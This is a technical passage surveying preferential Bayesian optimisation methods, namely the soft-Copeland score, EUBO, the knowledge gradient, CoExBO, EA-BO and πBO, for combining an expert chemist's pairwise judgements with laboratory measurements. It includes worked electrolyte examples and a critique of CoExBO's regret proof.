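*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference model's uncertainty also depends on the answers, unlike that of an ordinary surrogate. An answer that the model already predicted with near certainty barely reduces the uncertainty, while a surprising one reduces it more. This is a problem if the surprising answer was a mistake, because the model becomes more certain as well as less accurate.

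### The soft-Copeland score

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, model the pairs directly with a Gaussian process that takes both settings as input and predicts which will win. To search, they still need a single number for each setting, so they average its chance of winning over all possible opponents. This is called the soft-Copeland score. The older Copeland score is the share of opponents that a setting beats more often than not.

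Suppose electrolyte A beats B 80% of the time, A beats C 70% and B beats C 60%.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Soft-Copeland score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 70% | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| C | 30% | 40% | – | 0.35 | 0 |

If the answers come from one utility function, the score peaks at the same setting as the utility, because the setting with the highest utility has the best chance against every opponent and so the best average. Adachi and colleagues rely on this property in CoExBO, which learns the expert's belief function from comparisons and scores each setting in a similar way. But the utility is the expert's, so the peak marks the best electrolyte only if the chemist rates that electrolyte highest.

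The score does not preserve the scale of the utilities. Under the logistic model with a λ of 1, a setting with a utility of 10 scores almost exactly 1 against rivals at 1 and 0, and raising its utility to 20 makes no visible difference. The score also depends on the rivals, so a mediocre recipe scores well in a space full of bad ones. An optimiser can therefore use the score to decide where to search, but not as a prediction in millisiemens per centimetre.

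Modelling pairs doubles the number of inputs, so three variables become six, which González and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. But treating the pairs as related is still far better than treating them as separate. In their test on a two-variable function, Sparring, an algorithm that learns about each setting independently, needed around 4,000 comparisons to approach the solution that their method had found after 200.

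### When the answers contradict each other

No single utility function can produce the percentages for A, B and C, in which A beats B 80% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If B is better than C, A should beat C more often than it beats B. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives 74%, 76% and 54% instead. It reproduces each option's average win rate and treats the rest of the pattern as noise.

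Cycles are a more serious problem. They can arise even when an expert answers carefully, for example when weighing several criteria. Suppose electrolyte A conducts best, followed by B and then C. The order is B, C, A on cost and C, A, B on safety. A chemist who prefers whichever electrolyte is better on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the chemist expresses each of these preferences in 70% of answers, every option wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other. All three scores are then 0.5, the same as for a chemist who answers at random, even though this chemist's answers follow a clear rule.

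Adding a second copy of B, which beats the original half the time, breaks the tie. A's score rises to 0.57, because it has an extra opponent that it tends to beat, and C's falls to 0.43. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) criticises the ordinary Copeland score for the same weakness. The paper favours the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that at least ties with every single option. In the original cycle, this is an equal mixture of all three. For a laboratory that needs one recipe, this result mainly shows that the comparisons do not identify one.

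Contradictory answers can also move the peak of the soft-Copeland score away from an option that beats all the others. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, B scores 0.70 and A only 0.55. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls the option with the highest summed chance of winning the Borda winner. In the sets of preferences it examined, the Copeland and Borda winners were the same only 51% of the time.

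Several kinds of model can represent inconsistent preferences. A Gaussian process over pairs can represent a cycle, even though the averaging hides it, as long as its kernel does not force every preference to be a difference between two utilities. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers two other options. One is to learn several conflicting utilities, which in the example could stand for conductivity, cost and safety. The other is to include a limit of discernibility, a gap below which the expert cannot tell two settings apart. A chemist may then be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, but still prefer A to C.

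Xu and colleagues use a set of belief functions instead of a single probability distribution. They argue that a Gaussian process assumes people can always rank their options accurately, which often leads to inconsistent results. Their COBOL system limits how sharply a belief function may vary, then keeps every function within that limit that explains the expert's accept-or-reject answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It predicts a range for each setting, from the lowest to the highest value among these functions.

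Suppose, as a simplified case, that a chemist accepts the same recipe 7 times out of 10. The best-fitting chance of acceptance is 70%. If the model keeps every value whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum, the interval runs from 39% to 92%, and the model does not specify which values inside it are more likely. This is a cautious way to handle vague beliefs, but it still assumes that one belief function underlies all the answers, which would be false for an expert whose criteria shift from day to day.

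### Choosing the next pair

A space of 1,000 settings contains almost 500,000 pairs, so it matters which ones the person is asked to compare. The simplest approach is to pick pairs at random, as CoExBO does for its initial comparisons. If the good region covers 1/125 of the space, ten random pairs have a 15% chance of including at least one setting from it, and 100 pairs have an 80% chance. Only about one pair in 15,600 has both settings in the region, so the model learns almost nothing about which good setting is best. In an illustration by Adachi and colleagues, a belief learned from 100 comparisons was confident and accurate, while the peak of one learned from 10 missed the true optimum. In tests by González and colleagues on functions of one or two variables, the search settled on a poor solution within 200 comparisons when pairs were chosen at random.

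If the optimiser always asks about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, it can keep returning to the same tie, because the answer for two equally good settings remains a coin toss however often the expert gives it. González and colleagues instead look for pairs where the model's estimate of the probability of each answer is uncertain. Their best method draws one plausible preference function at random from the model, takes the setting that scores highest under it, and pairs it with the setting against which its chance of winning is most uncertain.

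Lin and colleagues derive a rule from the value of the answer. The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is the average, under the current model, of whichever utility in the pair turns out to be higher:

EUBO(x, x′) = E[ max( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

Suppose the current favourite has an estimated utility of 1.0. One challenger has an estimated utility of 0.9, and its gap to the favourite has a standard deviation of 0.2. Another has an estimated utility of 0.6, and its gap has a standard deviation of 1.0. The EUBO is 1.04 for the favourite and the first challenger, and 1.23 for the favourite and the second. The rule therefore selects the second pair for comparison, because the greater uncertainty makes the second challenger more likely to be much better than the favourite.

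Lin and colleagues prove that, if the expert never errs, the pair with the highest EUBO is the best choice when only one question remains. With probit noise, the expected utility after the answer falls short of the best noise-free value by at most 0.43σ. In the case at the start of this section, σ is 1 and the utility gap is 0.8, so the bound allows a loss of about half the gap. The guarantee is therefore weak when answers are noisy.

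The batch version, qEUBO, extends the rule to larger sets. Astudillo and colleagues found that it performed better than rival rules on five of six test problems when comparing pairs. Showing four options at a time reduced the number of questions, and going from four to six helped less. They also explain why expected improvement, a standard acquisition function, can stall when the data are comparisons. It gives the current favourite a low score once the favourite's value is well known, because measuring it again would bring no improvement, even though comparing a challenger with the favourite is the main way to find out whether the challenger is better.

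Unlike EUBO, Wu and Gardner's preference knowledge gradient accounts for noise in the next answer. For each of the two possible answers, it computes the highest estimated utility anywhere in the space after that answer, then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer. Researchers had thought this too hard to compute, since each answer makes the distribution non-normal. Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the updated mean, provided the distribution given the answers so far is approximated as normal.

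In the salt example, before the chemist has answered any questions, asking them to compare 1.0 and 1.6 mol/kg would raise the highest estimated utility from 0 to 0.43, whichever they prefer. Comparing 1.0 and 1.1 would raise it to only 0.15, because the answer would be mostly noise. That answer would still indicate the slope of the utility. If the chemist prefers 1.0, the highest estimated utility is at 0.75 mol/kg, well outside the pair.

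Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six functions with two to seven variables, with noise that made comparisons among the best 1% of settings wrong 10% or 30% of the time. At the 10% error rate, the knowledge gradient beat random pairs, EUBO and a version of expected improvement on five of the six functions. In a separate two-variable test with perfect answers, EUBO finished slightly closer to the optimum after 50 questions, with a shortfall of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The knowledge gradient's model included noise that wasn't there, so it chose pairs that were too far apart.

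### How many comparisons a search takes

None of this work establishes a minimum number of comparisons. Researchers choose a budget and report how well each method performs within it, so the figures below are the budgets they considered reasonable.

| Method | Size of problem | Comparisons per run | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues' sampling rule | 1–2 variables | 205 | Better than random pairs |
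| EUBO, comparing experimental outcomes | 3–9 outcomes | 75 | Close to a search that knew the true utility |
| qEUBO | 4–7 variables | 166–178 | Best on five of six problems with pairs |
| Preference knowledge gradient | 2–7 variables | 108–128 | Best on five of six functions with low noise |
| Local methods | 6–102 variables | 60–1,020, plus a few to start | Best in large, rugged spaces |

In the EUBO tests, the simulated expert compared measured or predicted results rather than recipes. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between asking all 75 questions in one session and spreading them over three, which matters if a laboratory can't consult its chemist after every batch.

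For qEUBO and the knowledge gradient, the budget is four random pairs per variable plus a fixed 150 or 100 questions, so it rises slowly with the number of variables. The difficulty can rise faster, because the volume of the space grows exponentially and a method that searches all of it covers it more thinly.

Menn and colleagues therefore search locally. Their most robust method, TuRPBO, picks challengers only from a box around the best setting so far. The box grows after several challengers in a row win and shrinks after several in a row lose. Two other methods use comparisons of settings near the current one to estimate which direction is uphill, then step that way. One of these, PrefSQP, also estimates the curvature. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) likewise estimates an uphill direction from comparisons of two points.

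Menn and colleagues allowed ten comparisons per variable. In spaces with many variables and steep peaks, the local methods did better than global ones such as qEUBO. On smooth functions the global methods often did better, because a local search that starts from two random points can get stuck on a minor peak. The team also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 variables. TuRPBO found the best controllers for both, but each run began from the best of 165 random controllers for the smaller robot and 510 for the larger. Without this initial selection, purely local methods were less reliable.

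A chemist who already has a workable recipe could provide such a starting point. Answering the questions would still take a long time. At one minute per comparison, the 330 questions for the smaller robot would take five and a half hours, and the 1,020 for the larger one would take 17 hours. Menn and colleagues used simulated answers and caution that real preferences may be noisier, inconsistent or dependent on context.

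## Combining preferences and measurements to pick the next trial

A laboratory that consults its chemist has measurements and the chemist's comparisons, and the optimiser must use both to choose the next trial.

CoExBO fits separate models to the preferences and the measurements, then merges their predictions to pick a trial. Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization (EA-BO), which Haltia and colleagues introduced in May 2026, fits one surrogate model to both and also chooses whether to run a trial or ask the expert another question.

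### CoExBO: two models and two candidates

CoExBO starts with a few trials and a batch of comparisons between random pairs. In their experiments, Adachi and colleagues used 10 trials and 100 comparisons. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser finds the setting with the highest UCB under the surrogate alone.
2. It finds a second setting in the same way, after adjusting the surrogate's predictions with the preference model.
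3. It shows the expert both settings, with an explanation of each.
4. The expert picks one, and the laboratory tests it.
5. The result updates the surrogate, and the expert's choice updates the preference model.

The expert's choice in step 4 decides the next trial and adds another comparison to the data. The expert can always pick the first candidate, which does not depend on their earlier answers.

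For the adjustment in step 2, the preference model gives each setting a soft-Copeland score and a variance. CoExBO rescales the score to the objective's units and treats it as a second prediction of the objective. Suppose the surrogate predicts a mean μ with variance σ², and the rescaled preference has mean p and variance v. CoExBO multiplies the two normal distributions, which gives another normal distribution:

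w = v + γ t² σ²

combined mean = (w μ + σ² p) / (w + σ²)

combined variance = w σ² / (w + σ²)

Here t is the round number and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The prediction with the smaller variance gets more weight. The term γt²σ² grows with each round, so the expert's influence fades.

The table applies the formula to three settings in the first round, using invented figures. The surrogate's standard deviation is 0.5 at all three, and κ is 2.

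| Setting | Surrogate mean | Preference mean (variance) | Combined mean | Combined standard deviation | Plain UCB | Adjusted UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 (0.25) | 1.50 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 (4) | 1.06 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 (0.25) | 1.20 | 0.35 | 2.20 | 1.91 |

At A, the two models have about the same uncertainty, so the combined mean is close to halfway between their means. At B, the preference model has much higher uncertainty than the other model, so it hardly changes the combined mean. Plain UCB selects C and adjusted UCB selects A, so the expert chooses between those two.

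The combined standard deviation is always smaller than the surrogate's, which affects exploration. At C, the two models agree exactly, yet the score falls from 2.20 to 1.91 because the agreement removes some of the uncertainty that UCB rewards. Choosing the adjusted candidate therefore reduces exploration where the preference model is confident and shifts the remaining exploration towards settings where the expert's answers provide little information. A larger κ strengthens this effect. Above a κ of about 3.4, B scores higher than A, even though the preference model is far more confident that A is good. The schedule in Srinivas and colleagues' proof gave a κ of 4.4 at the first trial in the earlier example, so an optimiser that followed it could pass over the expert's firmest recommendation.

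This loss of uncertainty is justified if the two predictions are independent estimates of the same quantity. In CoExBO, they are not quite independent, because the expert sees the surrogate's explanations before choosing and may partly repeat its predictions. They also do not quite estimate the same quantity, because a setting's chance of beating its rivals is not a conductivity, even after rescaling. Adachi and colleagues call their normal approximation of the score "probabilistically wrong", because the score lies between 0 and 1 while a normal distribution has no bounds. They argue that precision matters little here, because the score only has to indicate where the best setting might be.

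Measurements quickly outweigh the preference at settings close to a trial. If a trial near A cuts the surrogate's standard deviation there from 0.5 to 0.1, the preference's weight in the combined mean drops from about 50% to 4%. Adachi and colleagues contrast this with πBO, which applies the expert's belief regardless of how certain the surrogate is.

Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO on five standard functions with a simulated expert who saw the objective's values with a little noise. It beat the rival methods on four. On the fifth, the Rosenbrock function, which has a single peak, methods with and without human choices performed about the same. They conclude that an expert helps most when there are many minor peaks to avoid. However, their results count only trials, not the 100 initial comparisons or the one in each round.

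### EA-BO: one surrogate for all the evidence

EA-BO fits one Gaussian process over the objective f to measurements and the expert's answers together, without a separate preference model. It uses the probit formula for comparisons, with f in place of the utility. Because the measurements fix the scale, the expert's noise σ_c is the typical error in the expert's impression of each recipe, in units such as mS/cm. If there are several objectives, the laboratory must state in advance how to combine them into one score, and the expert then compares settings on that score.

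A single answer changes the predicted mean at every setting that is correlated with the pair. Let Δ be the objective at the winner minus the objective at the loser, and suppose that before the answer the surrogate gives Δ a mean of m and a variance of s². After the answer,

new mean at x = μ(x) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov[f(x), Δ] / ν

with ν = √(s² + 2σ_c²) and τ = m/ν

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Wu and Gardner derived this formula for a search that uses only comparisons, and Haltia and colleagues extended it to several objectives. The ratio φ/Φ reflects how surprising the answer is. It is 0.80 when both answers were equally likely and larger when the surrogate had predicted the other one. The covariance fixes which way each setting moves. If a setting's value tends to rise and fall with the winner's advantage, its predicted mean goes up.

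In the salt example, one trial at 1.0 mol/kg had given exactly 12 mS/cm, and the surrogate predicted 10.27 mS/cm at 1.6 mol/kg, with a standard deviation of 1.98. Suppose the laboratory now asks the chemist which of these two recipes conducts better.

| Chemist's noise σ_c (mS/cm) | Predicted chance of "1.0 is better" | Mean at 1.6 after "1.0 is better" | Mean at 1.6 after "1.6 is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
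| 0.5 | 79% | 9.60 | 12.85 |
| 2 | 69% | 9.69 | 11.57 |
| 5 | 59% | 9.92 | 10.78 |

A noisier chemist's answers move the surrogate's mean less, and the difference is greatest when the answer is surprising. But if the surrogate already gives an answer more than about an 80% chance, a little extra noise can make that answer move the mean slightly more, because the expected answer from a perfect judge adds little.

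An answer like this can save a trial. With κ = 2, UCB had ranked 1.6 ahead of 1.1 for the next trial. If a chemist with a σ_c of 0.5 says that 1.0 is better, the score at 1.6 falls from 14.23 to 12.74. That is below the new score of 13.07 at 1.1, so the laboratory would test 1.1 instead. The same answer from a chemist with a σ_c of 2 leaves 1.6 ahead, by 13.30 to 13.10.

EA-BO, which does not use UCB, applies the update formula to work out in advance how useful each possible answer would be. After the expert answers, it refits the whole surrogate by variational inference.

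### Whether to ask or to test

At each step, EA-BO finds the most useful trial and the most useful comparison, divides the expected gain of each by its cost, and takes the action with the higher ratio. The gain is the expected rise in the highest predicted mean anywhere in the space. Haltia and colleagues divide by cost instead of subtracting it because the gain per unit spent is what matters under a fixed budget. Subtraction can favour an expensive action with a large gain but a poor return.

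Suppose the laboratory can choose only between 1.0 and 1.6 mol/kg, a trial costs 5 units and a comparison costs 1. Since 1.0 gives 12 mS/cm, more information about 1.6 is useful only if it could raise the prediction for 1.6 above 12. A trial at 1.6 has a 19% chance of doing this and would raise the best predicted conductivity by 0.21 mS/cm on average, or 0.04 per unit of cost. A chemist with a σ_c of 0.5 has a 21% chance of preferring 1.6, which would raise the prediction for 1.6 to 12.85 mS/cm. The comparison's average gain is therefore 0.18 mS/cm for one unit of cost, so EA-BO chooses the comparison.

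If σ_c is 2, even an answer in favour of 1.6 raises its prediction only to 11.57. The recommendation stays at 1.0 whichever answer is given, so the comparison has a gain of zero and EA-BO runs the trial. A second answer in favour of 1.6 would take the prediction past 12, but the rule counts only the gain from the next action. Haltia and colleagues accept this limitation because computing a plan for the whole sequence of actions is too hard.

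### Results with simulated experts

Haltia and colleagues tested EA-BO on four benchmark functions. Branin has two variables and Hartmann6 has six. BraninCurrin and VLMOP2 each have two variables and two objectives, which the researchers combined with equal weights in the main tests. Each run started with no data and had a budget of 150 units. Each trial used 5 units and each comparison used 1. The table gives the value of the final recommendation as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over 50 runs.

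| Method | Branin | Hartmann6 | BraninCurrin | VLMOP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-BO | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| EA-BO, trials only | 0.988 | 0.929 | 0.853 | 0.998 |
| EA-BO, comparisons only | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| CoExBO, no initial comparisons | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.836 |
| CoExBO, 50 initial comparisons | 0.736 | 0.807 | 0.409 | 0.753 |
| CoExBO, 100 initial comparisons | 0.706 | 0.609 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
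| Random trials | 0.950 | 0.464 | 0.818 | 0.994 |

Comparisons improved the final result on Hartmann6 and BraninCurrin, but on the other two functions the version using only trials did just as well by the end. EA-BO's more consistent advantage was speed. It improved as fast as the comparison-only version at the start, then kept improving after that version levelled off.

EA-BO did less well when Haltia and colleagues combined the two objectives by scoring each setting on its worse one. This method makes the update formula approximate. On VLMOP2, EA-BO finished at 0.782, while its trials-only version and random trials both reached 0.911. On BraninCurrin, it still beat its trials-only version, by 0.863 to 0.710, but random trials did slightly better, at 0.890.

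Initial comparisons helped CoExBO improve faster once its trials began, but not by enough to make up for the trials they replaced. With five comparisons counted as one trial, 50 comparisons used up 10 of the 30 trials in the budget, and 100 used up 20. CoExBO's final result was best with no initial comparisons on three of the four functions, and practically tied on the fourth.

The share of the budget used by comparisons does not explain the whole gap between the methods, because CoExBO did worse than random trials on three functions even without initial comparisons. One of its two candidates is always the plain UCB choice, and in the same tests plain UCB alone reached 0.973 on Branin, against CoExBO's 0.767. Something else in the setup probably worsened CoExBO's results, perhaps the lack of the 10 initial trials that Adachi and colleagues gave it. The tests are good evidence that a large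 batch of comparisons can be a poor use of the budget when each comparison uses a fifth as much as a trial, but weaker evidence that one shared surrogate is better than two models.

Haltia and colleagues then kept the total budget at 150 on Hartmann6 and varied how much of it each comparison and each trial used. The numbers of comparisons and trials below follow from the reported shares of the budget.

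| Cost of a trial | Cost of a comparison | Budget spent on comparisons | Comparisons | Trials | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 150 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 5 | 145 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 20 | 65 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | 45 | 21 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 1 | 36% | 54 | 10 | 0.924 |
| 20 | 1 | 41% | 62 | 4 | 0.860 |

EA-BO stopped requesting comparisons when a comparison cost more than a trial. When comparisons cost far less than trials, it reached 86% of the best possible value in a six-variable space with about four trials. Raising the cost of a trial from 5 units to 20 added only 17 comparisons, which suggests that further comparisons soon provided little new information.

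The timing of the questions was more uneven than the totals. When a trial used 5 units of the budget and σ_c was 0.1, comparisons took 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last. The objective had a standard deviation of 1 in these tests, so this simulated expert was very accurate. If the objective's values were normally distributed, the expert would misrank about 3% of random pairs.

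As σ_c rose to 0.5, the early share fell to 87%, and at 1.0 it fell to 31%. Results were worst at an intermediate noise level of 0.3, where the one-step rule still assigned some value to comparisons in the middle of the run, although they had become a poor source of information. With a noisier expert, EA-BO stopped using comparisons sooner and did better. Measurement noise barely changed how the method divided its budget, but raising the standard deviation of that noise from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the final result from 0.986 to 0.880.

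### What an answer costs

The results depend on how much of the budget a trial uses relative to an answer, and in a real laboratory that ratio may be far from five to one. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a study of learning what people want from a robot, counts two minutes per question. If a trial takes an eight-hour day, the ratio in time is 240 to 1, and CoExBO's 100 initial comparisons would take less than half as long as one trial. For Dave and colleagues' robot, which ran 42 experiments in two working days, the ratio would be about 11 to 1, within the range that Haltia and colleagues tested.

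Experts in complex fields also resist labelling large numbers of random pairs, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*. Its system, HL-MBO, uses CoExBO's combination formula and pair of candidates to choose laser pulses for fusion experiments. Laboratories can fire only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year, so it is worth asking many questions to choose a shot well. Even so, the researchers reduced the number of questions by asking the physicists to mark promising ranges first, then drawing pairs only from those ranges. The search itself can still leave the ranges.

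Choosing questions well also saves time. In simulations, the method in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* needed 545 fewer questions than random selection to reach the same accuracy, which would save a person about 18 hours.

EA-BO assumes that every comparison takes the same effort, so its rule cannot account for the expert getting tired. It does stop asking when answers are no longer worth the effort. CoExBO asks at every round. As its two candidates move closer together, choosing between them becomes harder and matters less. In Adachi and colleagues' battery study, the expert's decision took most of the time needed to select a trial, although experts got faster during the search.

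### When the expert's judgement differs from the objective

The simulated experts in these tests judged the true objective with random errors. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that EA-BO would also treat a real expert's systematic errors as noise.

A single wrong answer can make the surrogate both less accurate and more certain. Suppose the true conductivity at 1.6 mol/kg is 9.5 mS/cm, but a mistaken theory leads the chemist to say that 1.6 is better than 1.0. With a σ_c of 0.5, the surrogate's prediction at 1.6 rises from 10.27 to 12.85, and its standard deviation falls from 1.98 to 1.10. The true value, which had been well within the expected range, is now about three standard deviations from the prediction. The laboratory would now recommend 1.6 without having tested it.

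EA-BO estimates σ_c from the data, which gives some protection against wrong answers. If measurements contradict the chemist often enough, the estimated noise rises and all the answers count for less. But EA-BO uses one noise level for the whole space, so a chemist who is wrong about one solvent also loses influence on the salts they know well. It also cannot distinguish consistently wrong answers from accurate ones until the laboratory runs trials that expose the mistake.

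One remedy is to model the expert's belief as a separate function and learn how closely that belief follows the objective. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (Huang, Filstroff and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that uses a neural network. The belief and the objective share the network's inner layers, which capture the overall shape, but each has its own output layer, so the objective's output can correct the expert's bias.

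The experiments simulated biased experts by adding a random smooth function to the objective, and asked each expert 100 questions before the first trial. Experts who answered at least 60% of questions correctly sped up the early search, and by the end the method matched or beat an ordinary search. When experts were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, the method did worse than an ordinary search. Using a separate function did not prevent harm by itself, because the useless answers had already shaped the layers that both functions share.

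Huang and colleagues also tested the method on people. Eight students studied plots of a two-variable function for two minutes, then answered 25 questions about which of two points was higher. They averaged between 70% and 76.5% correct on the three functions, with individual scores from 52% to 88%, and their answers sped up the search. These scores are far below the roughly 97% of Haltia and colleagues' default expert and closer to the 75% or so that a σ_c of 1 would give on random pairs. At that level, EA-BO largely stopped querying the expert. The comparison is rough because the method picked informative questions for the students, which may have been harder than random pairs.

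*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) also models comparisons and numbers as two related functions, but with the roles reversed. The objective is a passenger's preference for how a self-driving car behaves, which is learned from comparisons. The data that is easier to collect is a numerical score of how closely a simulated drive resembles human driving in general. One model treats the passenger's preference as the score plus a correction learned from the comparisons, and the other learns the correlation between the two functions from the data.

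The researchers collected 100 of the easy-to-obtain scores and then asked a simulated passenger to compare drives. Both models initially performed about as well as a preference-only search did after 10 to 15 comparisons, which would take 20 to 30 real drives. The model with the correction gave more consistent results across the five runs. Theiner and colleagues suggest that the correlation is hard to estimate from limited data. For EA-BO, Haltia and colleagues propose future work on a known or learnable correlation between the expert's mental model and the objective. In a laboratory, that estimate would have to come from the trials, which are the scarcest source of data.

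## Limiting wrong advice by a rule fixed in advance

EA-BO discounts a chemist's answers only after measurements have contradicted them, and by then a short campaign may have used up most of its trials. Other optimisers limit the expert's influence with a rule fixed before the search begins, without checking whether the advice is right. The rule may make the influence fade with each trial, cap it at a fixed level, or set aside some trials for the algorithm alone.

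Several of these methods have a no-harm guarantee that covers only how fast regret shrinks in a very long search. An optimiser could test the worst setting in the space 1,000 times, then switch to ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and still have the ordinary convergence rate, because a fixed loss at the start matters less and less as the trials go on. To judge a guarantee, a laboratory therefore has to know how much early harm it allows and which search it uses for comparison.

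### Fading influence in πBO

πBO takes the expert's belief about where the best setting lies and multiplies it into the acquisition function. At trial n, the score of a setting is

score(x) = acquisition(x) × π(x)^(c/n)

where π is the belief and c is a constant that expresses the expert's confidence. As n grows, the power c/n approaches zero and the multiplier approaches 1 everywhere, which leaves the ordinary acquisition function.

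Suppose the belief is 1 at its peak and 0.01 at the true optimum, and c is 10, the value Adachi and colleagues used when they compared πBO with CoExBO. At trial 10 the power is 1, so the optimum keeps 1% of its score. At trial 20 it keeps 10%, and at trial 40 it keeps 0.01^0.25, or about 32%. Even then, πBO will test the optimum only if its raw score is more than three times that of a setting at the belief's peak.

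A belief of 0.01 at the optimum is a fairly mild mistake. If an expert draws separate curves for three variables and each gives the optimum 0.01, the product is one in a million, and the optimum keeps 3% of its score at trial 40. A bell curve over a single variable can reduce the score further. If its standard deviation is a tenth of the range and its peak is seven tenths of the range from the optimum, the optimum keeps 0.2% of its score at the same trial.

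Hvarfner and colleagues prove their guarantee for expected improvement, an acquisition function equal to the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. They show that

worst-case loss with the belief ≤ (π_max / π_min)^(c/n) × worst-case loss without it

where the loss is the shortfall of the best setting found, and the worst case covers all objectives up to a certain roughness. In the first example above, the factor is 100 at trial 10 and 3.2 at trial 40, and it tends to 1. The long-run rate is therefore the same as for ordinary expected improvement. The proof applies when the kernel's length-scales stay fixed, though the researchers note that a known method extends it to length-scales estimated from the data.

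With three variables and a reasonably smooth kernel, the bound on the loss shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/3) ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many trials. Hvarfner and colleagues let the user control short-term performance through the belief and c, but warn that a c that is high relative to the number of trials can confine the search to the region the user already favoured.

In their own experiments they set c to a tenth of the planned number of trials. The power then ends at 0.1 whatever the budget, and an optimum with a belief of 0.01 finishes with 63% of its score. This reduces the score much less than a c of 10 does in a 40-trial search. But the factor in the theorem tends to 1 only if c stays fixed as the search gets longer, so a laboratory that scales c with its budget still has a factor of 1.6 at the end, however long the search.

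πBO's recovery from wrong beliefs was tested on three problems, with two, six and eight variables, by placing a narrow belief in the worst region of each. After 100 trials, πBO had reached about the same regret as an ordinary optimiser. With informative beliefs, it stayed ahead of the ordinary optimiser throughout, by up to a factor of ten. πBO draws its initial trials from the belief, so a wrong belief wastes some trials before the fading rule has any effect.

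### The fading weight in CoExBO

CoExBO's combination formula has fading built in. With σ² as the surrogate's variance and v as the preference's, the preference in round t receives a weight of

σ² / (v + γt²σ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + γt² + v/σ²)

in the combined mean. Since v/σ² cannot be negative, the weight is never more than 1/(1 + γt²). With the γ of 0.01 from the experiments, that is 99% in the first round, 1/2 at trial 10 and 1/17 at trial 40. These limits hold even if the preference model is completely certain.

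The rule also limits how much the advice can reduce exploration. The combined standard deviation is at least √(γt²/(1 + γt²)) times the surrogate's own, a factor of 71% at trial 10 and 97% at trial 40.

### What CoExBO's proof establishes

In their Theorem 2, Adachi and colleagues compare the shortfalls of the two candidates in a round, r₁ for the plain UCB candidate x₁ and r₂ for the preference-adjusted candidate x₂. They call a belief good if the true objective lies within the combined model's confidence band, which is κ combined standard deviations either side of the combined mean. For a good belief, the theorem states that

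r₂ / r₁ ≤ R, where R = √( w / (w + σ²) ) and w = v + γ(t − 1)²σ²

R is always below 1, so good advice should reduce the shortfall. For a bad belief, the limit is R + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the surrogate's mean at x₁ and the combined mean at x₂, divided by 2κσ(x₁). In Lemma 3, Adachi and colleagues state that r₂/r₁ tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows, which would give CoExBO the same convergence rate as UCB. The proof treats the objective as a draw from the surrogate's Gaussian process and covers a finite set of settings. They omit the extension to continuous spaces, which they say follows the steps of Srinivas and colleagues.

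The proof in their supplement does not establish the inequality. It takes upper limits on both shortfalls, 2κσ(x₁) for the plain candidate and 2κ times the combined standard deviation for the adjusted one, and divides the second limit by the first. The result is not an upper limit on r₂/r₁, because r₁ may be far smaller than its own limit. Suppose the limits are 2.0 for the plain candidate and 1.0 for the adjusted one, while the actual shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5. The ratio of the limits is then 0.5, but r₂/r₁ is 5.

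The theorem compares two bounds, so it shows that good advice tightens the bound on regret, but not that it lowers the regret itself. One step in the comparison also assumes that the surrogate's uncertainty is equal at the two candidates. The improvement shrinks as the advice fades, since R is at least 0.97 by trial 41.

Lemma 3 has a gap of its own. Its proof shows that the two candidates merge in the limit, and so do their shortfalls, but this does not determine the ratio of the shortfalls if both go to zero. For example, 1/t and 1/t² both go to zero as t grows, but the ratio of the first to the second grows without bound.

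A more direct argument, which is not in the paper, still reaches the conclusion about the long-run rate. Let G be the largest gap between the preference's prediction and the surrogate's, and let E be G plus the largest exploration bonus κσ. Since the preference's weight is at most 1/(1 + γt²), it can change the score of any setting by at most E/(1 + γt²). The adjusted candidate's plain UCB score is then within twice that amount of the highest score available. As long as the objective stays within the surrogate's confidence band, the candidate's shortfall is at most

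2κσ(x₂) + 2E / (1 + γt²)

The first term comes from the ordinary analysis of UCB. With γ at 0.01, the sum of 1/(1 + γt²) over all rounds is 15.2, so bad advice adds at most about 30E to the cumulative regret, however long the search lasts. Because this bound is constant, bad advice does not change the rate at which regret grows, whichever candidate the expert picks.

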